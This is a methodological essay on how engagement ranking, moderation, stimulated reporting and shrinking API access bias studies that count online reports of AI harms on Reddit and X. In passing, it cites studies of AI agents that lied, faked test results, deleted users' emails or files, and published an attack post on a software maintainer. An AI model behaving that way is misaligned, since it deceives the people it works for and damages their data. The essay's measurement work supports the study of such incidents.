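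Researchers cannot read the posts in an invite-only forum, but they can establish when it opened and roughly how many people joined. For r/4oforever, the opening date would show when counts of grief in the public forums probably became too low, and the membership would put a rough upper limit on how many mourners could have moved there.

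## How does engagement ranking decide which harms are noticed?

A post about an AI harm can survive moderation in a forum that researchers cover and still go almost unread, because Reddit and X rank the posts they show people. The unread post stays in the record, but ranking affects what is written next, because some people who see a popular post are journalists or researchers, and others have had a similar experience and may now write about it.

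### How Reddit and X order posts

Visitors to a subreddit can sort its posts by New (latest first), by Top (highest score within a chosen period) or by Hot, which combines score and age. Reddit has not published its ranking code since 2017. In the last public version, a post's Hot value is

$$H = \operatorname{sign}(s)\,\log_{10}\max(|s|,1) + \frac{t}{45{,}000}$$

where $s$ is upvotes minus downvotes and $t$ is the time of posting, in seconds after a fixed date in 2005. A post with ten times the score of another ranks level with it if it is 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours, older. Climbing from 1 point to 10 helps a post as much as climbing from 10 to 100, so the first few voters have the most influence. That matters in fan forums, where early readers may dislike complaints. A complaint at −10 ranks level with a post at +10 that is 25 hours older.

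The formula also puts posts that moderators remove by mistake at a disadvantage. If AutoModerator removes a post and a human restores it nine hours later, the post needs about five times the score of a new one to rank equally with it. Reddit may have changed the formula since 2017.

The code that X published in May 2026 predicts fifteen actions for each post. By August the number was about sixty, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code. When someone opens For You, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, scores each one by the weighted sum of its predicted actions, adjusts the scores, selects 50 posts and sends the reader 35 of them.

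*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the main positive weights in the August code: 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, quote or private share, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Marking a post "not interested" had a weight of −43.2 at that time, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model.

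Suppose two people report the same dangerous dosing advice, one in a calm paragraph and the other with a screenshot and an alarmed caption. The probabilities below are invented, and the weights are the ones from August.

| Action | Weight | Calm post: probability | Adds | Alarmed post: probability | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.050 |
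| Repost | 1 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.4% | 0.004 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.010 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.02% | −0.009 | 0.04% | −0.017 |
| Total | | | 0.023 | | 0.087 |

The alarmed post scores almost four times as high, although the reader is equally likely to like either post. The weights multiply the model's estimate of how likely one reader is to take each action, not the number of people who have taken it. Forty likes therefore do not make up for one copied link, although some commentary on the code implies that they do.

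The large negative weight probably hides some harms. If the chance that the reader marks the alarmed post "not interested" rose from 0.04% to 0.24%, the post's total score would fall to zero. Many people don't want posts about self-harm in their feed, so X may show such a post to few strangers even if the case is serious.

JOPR reports that, after computing the sum, the August code multiplied the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75 and cut an author's second post to 62.5% of its score. The code could also raise one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about the fifteenth position. An unknown user's complaint therefore has some chance of reaching strangers, but a smaller one than the same complaint from an account they follow.

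These settings change often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* said the same of platforms in general when Twitter first published its code in 2023. Mick lists five values of the "not interested" weight between August and the first release after 24 November 2026, the last of which is −55.72. Over the same period, the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 while the weight of copying a link stayed at 20, so copying a link went from 40 times the weight of a like to 28 times. Identical posts from August and December would not have had the same reach.

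The weights are also the easiest part to publish. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the code less transparent than it first appears. Earlier versions openly singled out Elon Musk's posts, but a model based on Grok now controls which posts are selected. Any preference that model learned in training would not appear as a line of code.

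### Experiments on X's feed

Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises an independent 2023 experiment on X's ranking. Researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and a browser extension recorded what appeared in the feeds. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists and more conservative posts, and it gave traditional news outlets less prominence. People assigned to it used X more, moved towards conservative policy priorities and tended to follow conservative activists.

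The demotion of news outlets matters most for AI harms. The experiment was about politics, but if For You also demotes news outlets' posts about AI, its readers will more often learn of a case from a campaigner's comment than from an article whose author checked the facts.

Nature Asia reports that moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views or on whom they followed, plausibly because the accounts they already followed stayed in their timelines. Researchers therefore can't remove the influence of ranking by studying people who have switched to the chronological feed, since past recommendations helped determine whom those people follow.

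A team led by Stanford researchers surveyed 715 randomly selected X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, then scored the posts in each user's For You and Following feeds against their answers. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into For You, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The researchers attribute this to people often responding to what angers them, which the system treats as interest. Stanford HAI does not report the size of the effect. If the researchers' explanation is right, an enthusiast who replies to a complaint about a chatbot to mock it would receive more such complaints.

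How far these results apply today depends on when X changed its system. Social Media Today reported in early 2026 that, according to Musk, AI alone had driven the algorithm since November. The 2023 experiment therefore tested an older system. Both systems rank by predicted engagement, so the effects may have the same direction today but a different size. Stanford HAI does not give the dates of the feeds in its study.

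The change also fell inside the five months that Shaffer Shane and colleagues studied. Most of their first month, 12 October to 12 November 2025, came before or during the change, and their last month came entirely after it. If the new system showed alarming screenshots to more people who use AI agents, more of them would have recognised and reported similar cases of their own. The count of incidents would then have risen even if the agents had behaved no worse. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the effect could have gone the other way.

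### Samples of popular posts

Ranking has its most direct effect when a researcher collects the posts with the highest scores. This is tempting because popular posts are easy to find and few enough to read. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts about AI harms, 900 about faulty code and 100 about the loss of a companion. If 1% of the code posts and 10% of the companion posts score above 100, a sample of posts above that score contains 9 about code and 10 about companions. Companion posts make up 10% of all the posts but 53% of the sample.

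A sample of posts chosen by engagement can't measure growth in the number of posts. A researcher who takes the top 100 posts of every month will always have 100, whether people wrote 500 or 5,000. If the number of people who vote doubles, more posts will pass a fixed threshold such as 100 upvotes, even if what people write hasn't changed.

Sorting search results by relevance causes a similar problem that is harder to describe, because outsiders don't know the formula. If the platform changes the formula between two searches, the results will differ for reasons unrelated to AI. Neither of the two large studies required posts to be popular. But Pataranutaporn and colleagues observed that pictures of couples are prominent among the most viewed posts in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which is good evidence of what members look at but weaker evidence of what they write.

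### Which posts reach the press

Journalists usually come across a case after other people have shared it. In September 2026 an X user called voxium wrote about a new job at a large company, saying that colleagues spent 12 to 13 hours a day approving the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. On 20 September the programmer Simon Willison quoted the post on his widely read blog, in *A quote from voxium* (2026). Two days later TechSpot reported it in *Engineer says Claude Code has made his job "soul-sucking"* (2026). The user had stayed anonymous for fear of the employer, and neither the blog nor the article identified the company.

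A post doesn't need a huge audience for journalists to report on it. Daily Dot's *ServiceNow Employees Are Leaving Amid Layoffs and AI Push, Redditors Claim* (2026) is based on a Reddit post with 174 upvotes and 48 comments, whereas the invented account of a food delivery company had tens of thousands of upvotes. The named employer and topical subject probably mattered more than the number of upvotes. Researchers therefore can't correct for journalists' choices using upvotes alone.

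Attention also improves the evidence about some cases. When an agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a software library, Shambaugh wrote a detailed account of it. The agent's owner later released its instructions, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that they contained nothing explicitly designed to provoke the attack. Few obscure cases get that kind of check. Widely shared cases are therefore often the best evidence that a harm exists, though they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

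Publicity can also change how often a harm occurs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite a case involving Replit's coding agent that appeared on X first and attracted enough attention to force an update. If the update worked, similar incidents would become rarer just as more people were looking for them.

### When publicity produces more posts

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, with no rise in the events themselves. A viral post about an agent that faked its test results can make other programmers check their own agents' work, which raises $p_{\text{notice}}$. They also see that people take such stories seriously, which raises $p_{\text{post}}$. Some will describe incidents from months earlier, so the reports will cluster after the viral post even if the events did not.

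A simple model gives an idea of the size. Let $b$ be the usual number of reports a day, $a$ the proportional increase in reports just after the publicity, and $\tau$ the number of days in which the increase falls to about a third of its starting size. If it fades exponentially, then

$$\text{extra reports} = b \, a \, \tau$$

If there are normally two reports a day and publicity initially triples that rate ($a = 2$), with $\tau = 10$ days, it adds 40 reports, about 38 of them in the first 30 days. The month's count rises from 60 to 98, or by 63%. Several viral cases in close succession would look like a steady increase.

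Most of these extra reports may be true. They bring the count closer to the real number of harms but make the trend less reliable. However, a user who sees a popular screenshot may coax a chatbot into the same behaviour, or fake it, to get similar attention. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their model to reject provoked conversations, but it can only do so if the provocation is visible in the post.

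News coverage of their study can't have caused the fivefold growth that it reported, because the study stopped collecting data on 12 March 2026 and the news stories that the OECD's monitor lists about it date from 27 and 28 March. The coverage could have raised later counts by the Loss of Control Observatory, including its July total, because X users now knew that someone was collecting such screenshots. The observatory could look for a jump in the weeks after 27 March, although a new model release at the time might also explain one.

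### Authors learn what spreads

Frequent posters notice which of their posts do well, and others publish advice for them. Hutchinson's article on the August code was about how to get more reach, and Mick ends with lists of what the system rewards and penalises. Someone with a complaint about a chatbot could reasonably conclude that a screenshot and a provocative claim will reach more people than a careful description.

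The search used by Shaffer Shane and colleagues favours the same style because it requires an image or shared conversation and a sign of alarm or scheming. If users who used to write "my agent deleted a folder, annoying" now write "it LIED to me" above a screenshot, an event that would previously have been missed enters the data, and $p_{\text{detect}}$ in the formula for the expected count goes up.

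Better evidence also raises the scores that posts receive. The researchers' scale gives a 2 to a claim without evidence, a 4 to unusual behaviour with incomplete evidence, and a 5, the threshold for an incident, to clear evidence. The proportion of screened posts that reached 5 rose from 0.2% in the first month to 0.6% in the last. The researchers accept that this rise could reflect more attention to, and reporting of, high-quality evidence, as well as more misbehaviour. They could test this by having people rate a random set of posts from both months, with dates hidden, on how complete the evidence is and how bad the behaviour is. If only the completeness had improved, the growth would largely reflect a change in how people post.

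X has begun to discourage some of these habits. According to Mick, X added labels on 19 November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says a labelled post gets no credit for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that the final switch is on. Posts labelled as insulting people no longer reach strangers through For You. An angry complaint about a company's staff may therefore have reached more people in the summer of 2026 than it would now.

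### From a Reddit post to an official record

An entry in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, dated 9 July 2026, is titled "AI System Claude Fable 5 Leads to Mass Developer Layoffs at Software Company". It is based on a viral Reddit post whose author claimed that a mid-sized software company had dismissed more than 90% of its developers and kept eight, because Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 could handle most of the work. The monitor uses news articles, so the post presumably reached it through press coverage.

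The monitor's software classified the case as an AI incident, meaning harm has occurred, rather than a hazard, meaning harm plausibly could occur. In its explanation, the software described the information as "unverified and anonymous" but treated the clear description of job losses as sufficient. The title omits the word "claims", which appears in the summary below it. The entry is hard to correct because it names neither the company nor the country. If the story is true and the company's name comes out later, the monitor may well log the same layoffs again.

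One doubtful entry hardly affects the monitor's total, which was about 16,300 at that time. It matters more to a user who searches for job losses caused by a particular model and finds only a few cases.

The monitor also records counts of many posts as single entries. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* records the nearly 700 cases in the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues as one incident. A later entry does the same with the more than 300 cases in the observatory's July total. Counting these entries gives two incidents, while adding up the numbers in their summaries gives about 1,000. Individual cases already in those totals, such as the agent that deleted a user's emails, may also have their own entries.

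The entry for the study lists 15 news articles, seven of them in Greek, which the software classified separately. It labeled 14 as reporting an incident and one, from The Cool Down, as reporting a hazard, on the grounds that no direct harm had been reported. All the articles covered the same study, so the difference came from how each journalist had written about it. In the entry for July, the software listed "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among its reasons (OECD), although the observatory had cautioned that most of its incidents caused no significant harm.

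The OECD could make these entries much less misleading by recording the type of original source for each case. Users could then exclude cases known only from an anonymous post and entries that report another organisation's total.

### What merging duplicates can fix

A viral incident often produces many posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged such posts in two automatic steps, then reviewed 14 viral incidents by hand to make sure each appeared only once. They removed 197 posts, 111 of them about the deleted emails.

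Any remaining duplicates would not change the main result much. If each of the 14 viral incidents had five extra copies in the data, all in the last month, removing those 70 copies would lower that month's count from 319 to 249 and the growth from 4.9-fold to 3.8-fold.

Each stimulated report describes a separate event, so these reports correctly remain after duplicates are merged. If incidents had grown only as fast as the screened posts, by a factor of 1.7, the last month would have had about 110, which leaves another 209 to explain. For stimulated reports to account for all 209, each of the 14 viral cases would have had to prompt about 15 people to post convincing evidence of a different incident, even if all 14 had occurred in that month. That is possible, but it would be a large response for most of the 14, and the researchers have not published the data needed to check it, such as the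 date of each viral case and the reports that followed.

Popular cases can also lead to the opposite error, merging separate events into one. The second automatic step merged posts about the same product and behaviour only if their wording was similar enough, but people who report their own experience after a viral post may borrow its words. The researchers acknowledge that they may have merged distinct incidents as well as missed duplicates. Publishing the number of posts behind each incident would help readers judge both errors and see which cases had become popular.

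### Collecting posts without the ranking

In a complete or random sample, popularity doesn't affect which posts a study contains. Reddit numbers its posts sequentially, so a researcher can draw numbers at random and request those posts. This is impractical on X, where post numbers encode the time of posting to the millisecond and most possible numbers belong to no post. Researchers can instead choose random minutes, spread over all hours and days of the week, and collect every post from those minutes that matches a search. Both methods depend on what the platforms allow.

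Random sampling works well for common subjects but captures too few rare events. About one in ten of the posts that Rowe and colleagues collected was flagged as an AI harm, so a random 10,000 of them would contain about 1,000 flagged posts, enough to estimate the share to within about 6% of its value at 95% confidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found one incident per 4,860 posts even after using a search to filter them, so a random 100,000 of those posts would contain only about 21 incidents. Studying rare harms requires collecting every post that matches a search, plus a small random sample of posts that don't match, to estimate what the search missed.

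Researchers planning a study can collect posts newest-first, checking each forum's New listing every few minutes and saving every post before readers have voted on it. This also captures posts that human moderators later remove, and a second visit after a week shows which posts are gone and how popular the others became. The method can't recover older posts, and a gap in collection during a busy week loses the posts needed to study a burst.

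Weighting each post by its views shows what the public has seen of AI harms, which is useful to someone studying fear of AI or deciding which rumours to address. It is the wrong weight for estimating how many people suffered a harm. A researcher whose existing sample favoured popular posts would need to do the reverse and give less weight to posts with many views. That works only if unpopular posts had some chance of entering the sample, and a list of top posts gives them none. The calculation is feasible on X, which displays view counts, but Reddit mostly shows them only to a post's author and moderators. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that X's August release lets users see whether it has restricted their content, so a researcher could also check ranking by asking people who complained about a chatbot to look.

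To separate reports prompted by publicity from a real increase in harm, a researcher can compare how reports change in the weeks before and after a publicised case with the change for a similar product that was not in the story. Suppose reports about the publicised agent rise from 20 to 60 in a fortnight, while reports about a rival rise from 20 to 30. Relative to the rival's, the publicised agent's reports have doubled. This comparison will understate the effect of publicity if the story also prompted the rival's users to post, and overstate it if the publicised agent had actually become worse, for instance after a faulty update that also caused the viral case.

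Reading the posts helps to tell whether publicity or a change in the agent caused a rise in reports. If many of the new reports describe events from before the story, publicity explains them. If the events are recent and continue after the attention fades, the agent has probably changed. This check requires enough posts that include dates, and a fairly high starting count. The X study began at two incidents a day, or about 28 in a normal fortnight. At that rate, chance alone will often produce anything from 18 to 38, so only a large jump would stand out.

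## How much can researchers collect, and can they measure what is gone?

Platforms decide whether researchers can collect posts before anyone votes on them or check a week later which ones have gone. Until 2023, researchers could download posts from Reddit and X for little or nothing through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request data directly. X then ended free access and introduced a plan at $5,000 a month, which Michigan Public (2023) described as too costly for most academics. At that price, access for the five months that Shaffer Shane and colleagues studied would have cost $25,000, about seven times what Rowe and colleagues spent on computing. X has since changed its prices. Reddit also began charging in 2023 but said academics would keep free access.

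### Reddit closes its public channels

On 30 September 2026 Reddit announced that it would end public access to its Data API in March 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2026 | Reddit stops accepting new requests for public API access |
| 13 November 2026 | RSS feeds stop |
| 12 January 2027 | Reddit starts cutting off apps that have not registered or responded to it |
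| March 2027 | Public API access ends for everyone who still has it |

The first two dates have passed, so a team planning a new study can no longer apply for public access. In August Reddit was still promising to "continue to support limited public API access", but its September plan exempts only partners with written agreements. Everyone else has to move to Reddit's Developer Platform, and more than 14,000 apps and bots have registered to do so, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*. Apps on that platform generally run in subreddits whose moderators have installed them, so a researcher using it would probably need consent from the moderators of each subreddit.

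RSS feeds let any program check a page for new posts without logging in, which made them an easy way to collect posts before human moderators removed them. Reddit ended its feeds because of scraping, the automated copying of web pages. It told users that "there is no replacement" for feeds of forums they do not moderate.

Reddit also plans to require most visitors to log in, though the homepage will stay open to everyone (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). About 59% of its daily visitors were logged out in the third quarter of 2026, and it will begin testing the change outside the United States (Oberoi, 2026, *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*). Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, gave protection from scraping as one of three reasons for the change. *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026) quotes the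 other two, a better experience for users and a stronger advertising business. The login requirement could alter the posts as well as access to them. Some people who now find a chatbot forum through a search engine will open an account and may start posting, while others will never see the forum. Complaints about AI in the test countries could therefore change for reasons unrelated to AI.

Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* still offers non-commercial access to researchers at accredited universities and participants in a programme called Reddit for Researchers. In *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*, OpenMined, Reddit's partner in the programme, describes it as a beta with "dozens of researchers", whose subjects include health information and the detection of AI-generated content. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the editors of incident databases are outside universities,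 so they would need a place in this programme or a paid agreement.

The policy also limits apps to the subreddits they need. This is a sensible privacy rule, but a team that must name its forums in advance cannot follow users who move to new ones. Rowe and colleagues avoided part of this problem by sampling all active subreddits before choosing 1,000.

Companies can buy better access. Meltwater (2026), which sells media monitoring to businesses, announced in February that it would keep its access to Reddit's enterprise data as an official partner. Google, which makes Gemini, also has a data agreement with Reddit. Chatbot makers may therefore be able to study complaints about chatbots that outside researchers cannot collect.

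Researchers still use older copies of Reddit. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used Pushshift data on three subreddits that ended by December 2024, before the spread of AI agents. Universities also keep their own collections. A databank at Queensland University of Technology is still growing and holds 6.7 million posts and more than 131 million comments from 593 Australian subreddits (Fleet, *Exploring AusReddit*). It could show how Australians write about AI in their local forums, but not what happened in r/ChatGPT.

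### The European right to X's data

The European Union gives some researchers a legal claim to data from X. Article 40(12) of its Digital Services Act requires "very large online platforms", which the European Commission designates by number of users, to let qualified researchers access publicly accessible data. The research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public security. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for giving researchers too little access. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) report in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* that the Commission has also made preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over researcher access.

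Applicants can wait weeks or months, and some platforms ask to see drafts before publication. Platforms have also rejected projects on the grounds that they did not exclusively study systemic risks within the EU. That narrow reading could exclude much research on AI harms. For example, a study that uses X posts to count how often another company's coding agent deletes files would fit the article badly, because X is only where people complain. The article would better suit a study of sexual deepfakes that people make with Grok and spread on X, since X contributes to that harm.

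The duty applies to Reddit only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform. The Commission had not done so in August 2024, when the US congresswoman Zoe Lofgren (2024) wrote to Reddit about access for researchers. Its current list is worth checking before planning a study, because a designation would give researchers a legal claim to access just as Reddit closes its public API.

### Scraping and the courts

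Reddit and X both forbid scraping without permission in their terms. Reddit has sued companies it accuses of doing so, including Anthropic. In September 2026 a federal judge, Trina Thompson, sent Reddit's five claims against Anthropic back to a state court. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, reports that Thompson found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement and cited 100,000 alleged visits by its bots. The ruling settled which court would hear the case, not whether Anthropic broke the agreement. Still, if automated visits can bind a company to a platform's terms, a university team that scrapes the same pages could face a similar argument.

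In its other suit, Reddit accuses SerpApi, a company that sells copies of search results, of taking Reddit posts from Google's pages and supplying them to the AI search company Perplexity. Reddit relies on the part of US copyright law that forbids people to get around technical locks. A Manhattan federal judge largely declined to dismiss the suit (Law360, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*; MediaPost, *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi*, 3 August 2026). Techdirt, where Masnick and Cushing have covered the case critically, objects that Reddit's users, not Reddit, own the copyright in their posts, and that SerpApi scraped Google rather than Reddit. Another judge dismissed a similar suit by Google in July, though Google may file it again.

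Neither case involves academic research or has produced a final judgment, but both make search engines a risky substitute for the API. Search results would also be a poor sample, since Google ranks pages and omits most of them.

### What official research interfaces leave out

Official access would largely replace scraping if it returned the posts that users see. Bekavac and Mayer tested this on TikTok and Instagram. They did not test Reddit or X, so their percentages are not direct evidence about either.

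Researchers ran one test account each on Instagram and TikTok. The Instagram account browsed the Explore feed from July to November 2024, around the US presidential election, and the TikTok account browsed For You in January and February 2025, before the German federal election. Software scrolled through the feeds, liked political posts and saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, including more than 4,000 posts. Between March and June 2025, the researchers requested the same posts through the platforms' official research interfaces. They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

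The two losses seem to have different causes. Instagram's owner, Meta, long gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49.35% of the posts shown to the test account came from smaller accounts. That rule alone would explain nearly all of the loss. Meta has relaxed the rule twice.

| Smallest account included | Date of the rule | Share of the test account's posts excluded |
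|---|---|---|
| 25,000 followers | Before November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 followers | From November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 followers | From November 2025 | 2.47% |

The finding that half of Instagram's posts were missing therefore reflects an old rule more than the current one. It also shows how much one platform setting can change the evidence. Under the 25,000-follower rule, researchers could not have seen a post by a mother with 200 followers reporting that a chatbot had harmed her son, even if Instagram had recommended it to a million people.

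Bekavac and Mayer checked the TikTok posts on three dates and found that 17.7% were gone from the platform on 17 February 2025 and 23.3% on 4 March. The research interface was missing about 25% a little later, so posts that nobody could see any more may explain most of that gap. If so, a researcher who had saved the posts on the day they appeared would have kept nearly all of them. Bekavac and Mayer do not divide the loss between causes, because the platforms give no reason when a post is missing.

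Only 53.57% of the political posts were still online on 4 March, compared with 79.15% of the others, so a researcher who collected posts then would have underestimated how much of the feed was political. Popular posts disappeared too, and between 32% and 42% of the missing posts already had more than 100,000 plays. These results come from one account that sought out posts about a single German party during an election, when platforms may moderate more strictly, so posts about AI harms could disappear faster or slower.

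Researchers also miss posts because of delays. A new TikTok video can take up to 48 hours to reach the research interface, and posts from new accounts on Meta's platforms can take four days, so a post that a moderator removes on the first day may never arrive. Livestreams and Instagram's day-long Stories never appear in the interfaces. For posts that do arrive, the interfaces omit much of the data that the platform sends to a user's browser. On Instagram, the missing data includes labels that, judging by their names, record whether the platform detected AI-generated content, which would be valuable to anyone studying deepfakes.

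TikTok limits researchers to 100,000 records a day. At that rate, collecting 3.39 million posts, the number Shaffer Shane and colleagues screened, would take 34 days, and some posts would disappear before researchers reached them.

The same audit would be possible on X. A team with official access could save the posts that For You shows to its test accounts, then request those posts through the official interface a day, a week and a month later. If the team set up one account to show interest in AI agents and another to show interest in AI companions, it could compare how often complaints about each go missing from the interface.

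### Measuring removals on Reddit

The most informative of several ways to count what Reddit's moderators take down is to save each post as it appears and check it again later. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019) did this with comments from May 2016 to March 2017. A program saved every comment from Reddit's public stream, requested each one again after 24 hours, and noted those whose text Reddit had replaced with "[removed]". It then looked up their original text in its own log, which produced 4.6 million removed comments.

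About 1.05 million of the removed comments, or 23%, were replies to other removed comments. The researchers discarded these because moderators had told them that removing a comment sometimes removes all its replies automatically. Such replies are a poor guide to what moderators dislike, but they are still lost evidence. If 30 people reply to a comment about a dangerous chatbot answer by describing dangerous answers they received, removing that comment can also remove all 30 replies.

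Two groups of removals escape this method. The smaller one consists of those that happen after the second visit. Since human moderators make nearly all their removals within a week, a visit after seven days catches most of what a 24-hour check misses. The larger group consists of posts that AutoModerator or Reddit's own filters remove before the first capture. Suppose people submit 1,000 posts, a filter removes 200 on arrival, and human moderators later remove 80 of the other 800. The two visits show a removal rate of 10%, but the true rate is 28%. In general, if $f$ is the share that filters remove on arrival and $s$ is the share of the remaining posts removed between the visits, the full removal rate is

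$$R = f + (1-f)\,s$$

and the two visits measure only $s$.

Bots made about three quarters of the post removals in Li and colleagues' logs. If every bot had acted before the first capture, a researcher who captured the posts twice would have found only the remaining quarter of removals. The real share is higher because some bots act later. Capturing posts faster would not help much, because a post that a filter holds back from a new account never appears in the public stream, however often the researcher checks.

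A simpler method is to visit once and count the "[removed]" and "[deleted]" markers. This needs no earlier copy, but it shows only that something was there. When Chandrasekharan and Gilbert collected their data, Reddit discarded a removed comment's text and every other public field, including the subreddit name, except its ID number. A researcher who arrived after the removal could not tell whether the comment came from a chatbot forum. If a moderator removes a woman's post about her chatbot and she then deletes it, a single label also cannot record both events or their order.

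Reddit also shows "[deleted]" in place of the author's name when someone closes an account, even if the comment's text survives. About 25% of comments in an archive of Reddit came from closed accounts, according to earlier research that Medvedev and colleagues discuss. A program that searched every field for "[deleted]" would count all of these comments as lost, though many were still readable. The missing names do hinder studies that follow accounts, because researchers can't tell which of these comments share an author.

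Of these sources, only moderators' logs record what AutoModerator removed on arrival. They also show which posts a human later restored, but they omit author deletions because those are not moderators' actions. The main difficulty is getting the logs, since most of the subreddits that Li and colleagues invited did not take part. The moderators who agree may be those most comfortable with scrutiny, and moderators who quietly remove complaints about their forum's favourite product have little reason to share their logs.

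A few moderation logs could still improve estimates for forums without them. In a forum that shares its log, a researcher can also save posts, visit them twice, and calculate what fraction of the logged removals they found this way. If the fraction were 30% in several AI forums with similar filters, the researcher could cautiously apply it to comparable forums without logs. The estimate would be unreliable wherever the filters differ, so the researcher would need to ask moderators at least whether they filter new accounts.

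The last method is to look for gaps in Reddit's sequential numbering of posts and comments, since a number missing from an archive suggests a missing item. According to Medvedev and colleagues, Gaffney and Matias used this method to check a well-known Reddit archive covering January 2006 to February 2016 and found that 0.043% of comments and 0.65% of posts were missing. The gaps were very uneven, with around 80% of posts missing before 2008. Medvedev and colleagues doubt that every gap is a lost post, because the site may skip numbers for technical reasons and a later attempt to collect the data again had the same gaps.

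Gaps in post numbers measure how complete an archive is, but they don't measure how much moderators remove, because a removed post usually keeps its number and its marker and so leaves no gap. The method is most useful for finding weeks when the collecting program failed. It does not work on X, where post numbers are not consecutive.

All four methods will become harder after March 2027. Repeated visits and marker counts need a connection that can request millions of posts, and gap checks need a large archive. Logs depend on moderators rather than on Reddit's API, though moderators may need an approved app to export them. Only teams that already have access can collect a baseline for AI forums before the change, and they have only a few months to do it.

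### Returning to the scheming posts

Without special access, anyone can open the X posts listed in *Scheming in the wild* and record which are still there. Checking one post for each of the 698 incidents, at one a minute, would take less than 12 hours. No one seems to have published such a check.

X usually shows one notice for a post that its author deleted and another for an account that X suspended or that its owner made private. The checker should record which notice appears, along with the AI product, the kind of incident, the date and, if the account still exists, its number of followers. Grouping the results by kind of incident would show whether, for example, posts about deleted databases stay up longer than posts about agents that lied. Comparing posts about Grok with posts about other systems would give only a first indication of whether X treats complaints about its owner's product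 differently, since Grok's users may also delete their own posts more often.

The results need a comparison group, because posts disappear from X for many reasons unrelated to AI. For each listed post, the checker could choose an ordinary post about software, posted the same day by a similar account. The ordinary posts have to come from a list someone saved at the time, because searching X today would find only posts that survived and make the incident posts look unusually short-lived.

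Small groups limit what the check can show. With 50 posts in each of two groups, losses of 10% and 30% would probably reflect a real difference, but the gap between 10% and 15% could easily be due to chance.

The check would also show what a repeat of the original study would find today. The posts are now roughly 9 to 14 months old. If 2% of the remaining posts disappear each month, researchers could still find about 50 of the first month's 65 incidents and about 264 of the last month's 319, so growth would appear to be 5.3-fold instead of 4.9-fold. Losses would have to be much faster than this, or concentrated in the early posts, to change the study's conclusion.

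Some disappearances improve the record, as when a user deletes a screenshot that was exposed as a fake or X removes an account that posted many hoaxes. The checker should look for replies or articles that explain why a post disappeared. The check cannot detect posts that disappeared before Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for them. If the published list led readers to pester the people who wrote the posts, some will have deleted posts that would otherwise have survived.

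### Keeping what authors deleted

A study that measures deletion more carefully holds more text that people have tried to withdraw. After discussing this with their university's ethics board and with colleagues, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert used comments that moderators had removed, because those show how communities are governed. They left out comments that users had deleted themselves, which "felt qualitatively different" to everyone they consulted. They also withheld the names of authors and subreddits from the link to each comment.

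It is reasonable to treat posts removed by moderators differently from posts deleted by their authors. Someone whose post a moderator removed wanted others to read it and may be glad that a researcher did, while someone who deleted their own post has changed their mind, perhaps because an employer recognised the story or a stranger sent threats. But keeping a removed post can also be harmful, for instance when it names another person. Leaving out usernames gives limited protection, since anyone with an older archive can search for the exact words and find the author.

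Leaving out all deleted posts also has a drawback. People are probably more likely to delete a post about falling in love with a chatbot than a complaint about faulty code, so if researchers discard every trace of deleted posts, their data will understate the more intimate harms.

Platform rules often determine which posts researchers can keep. Reddit and X have long required developers who hold their data to delete posts that users have deleted. TikTok makes researchers refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever is no longer available, while Meta sends out lists of posts to erase and suspends researchers who do not comply. These rules at Meta and TikTok apply whether the author or a moderator took the post down. A team that later repeats an analysis will have fewer posts and may reach a different result, even if neither team made a mistake.

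Researchers can protect authors and still keep most of the information they need for counting. They can sort each post into a category soon after saving it. If they check again and find that the author has deleted it, they erase the text, username and post number and add one to a tally, such as "emotional dependence, March, deleted within a week". They can then use the tallies to measure how much each category shrinks. They should merge small categories, because a tally of one in a small forum could identify a person. They should also confirm with their ethics board and the platform that the rules allow this method. The databank at Queensland University of Technology similarly offers other researchers searchable totals rather than the posts themselves.

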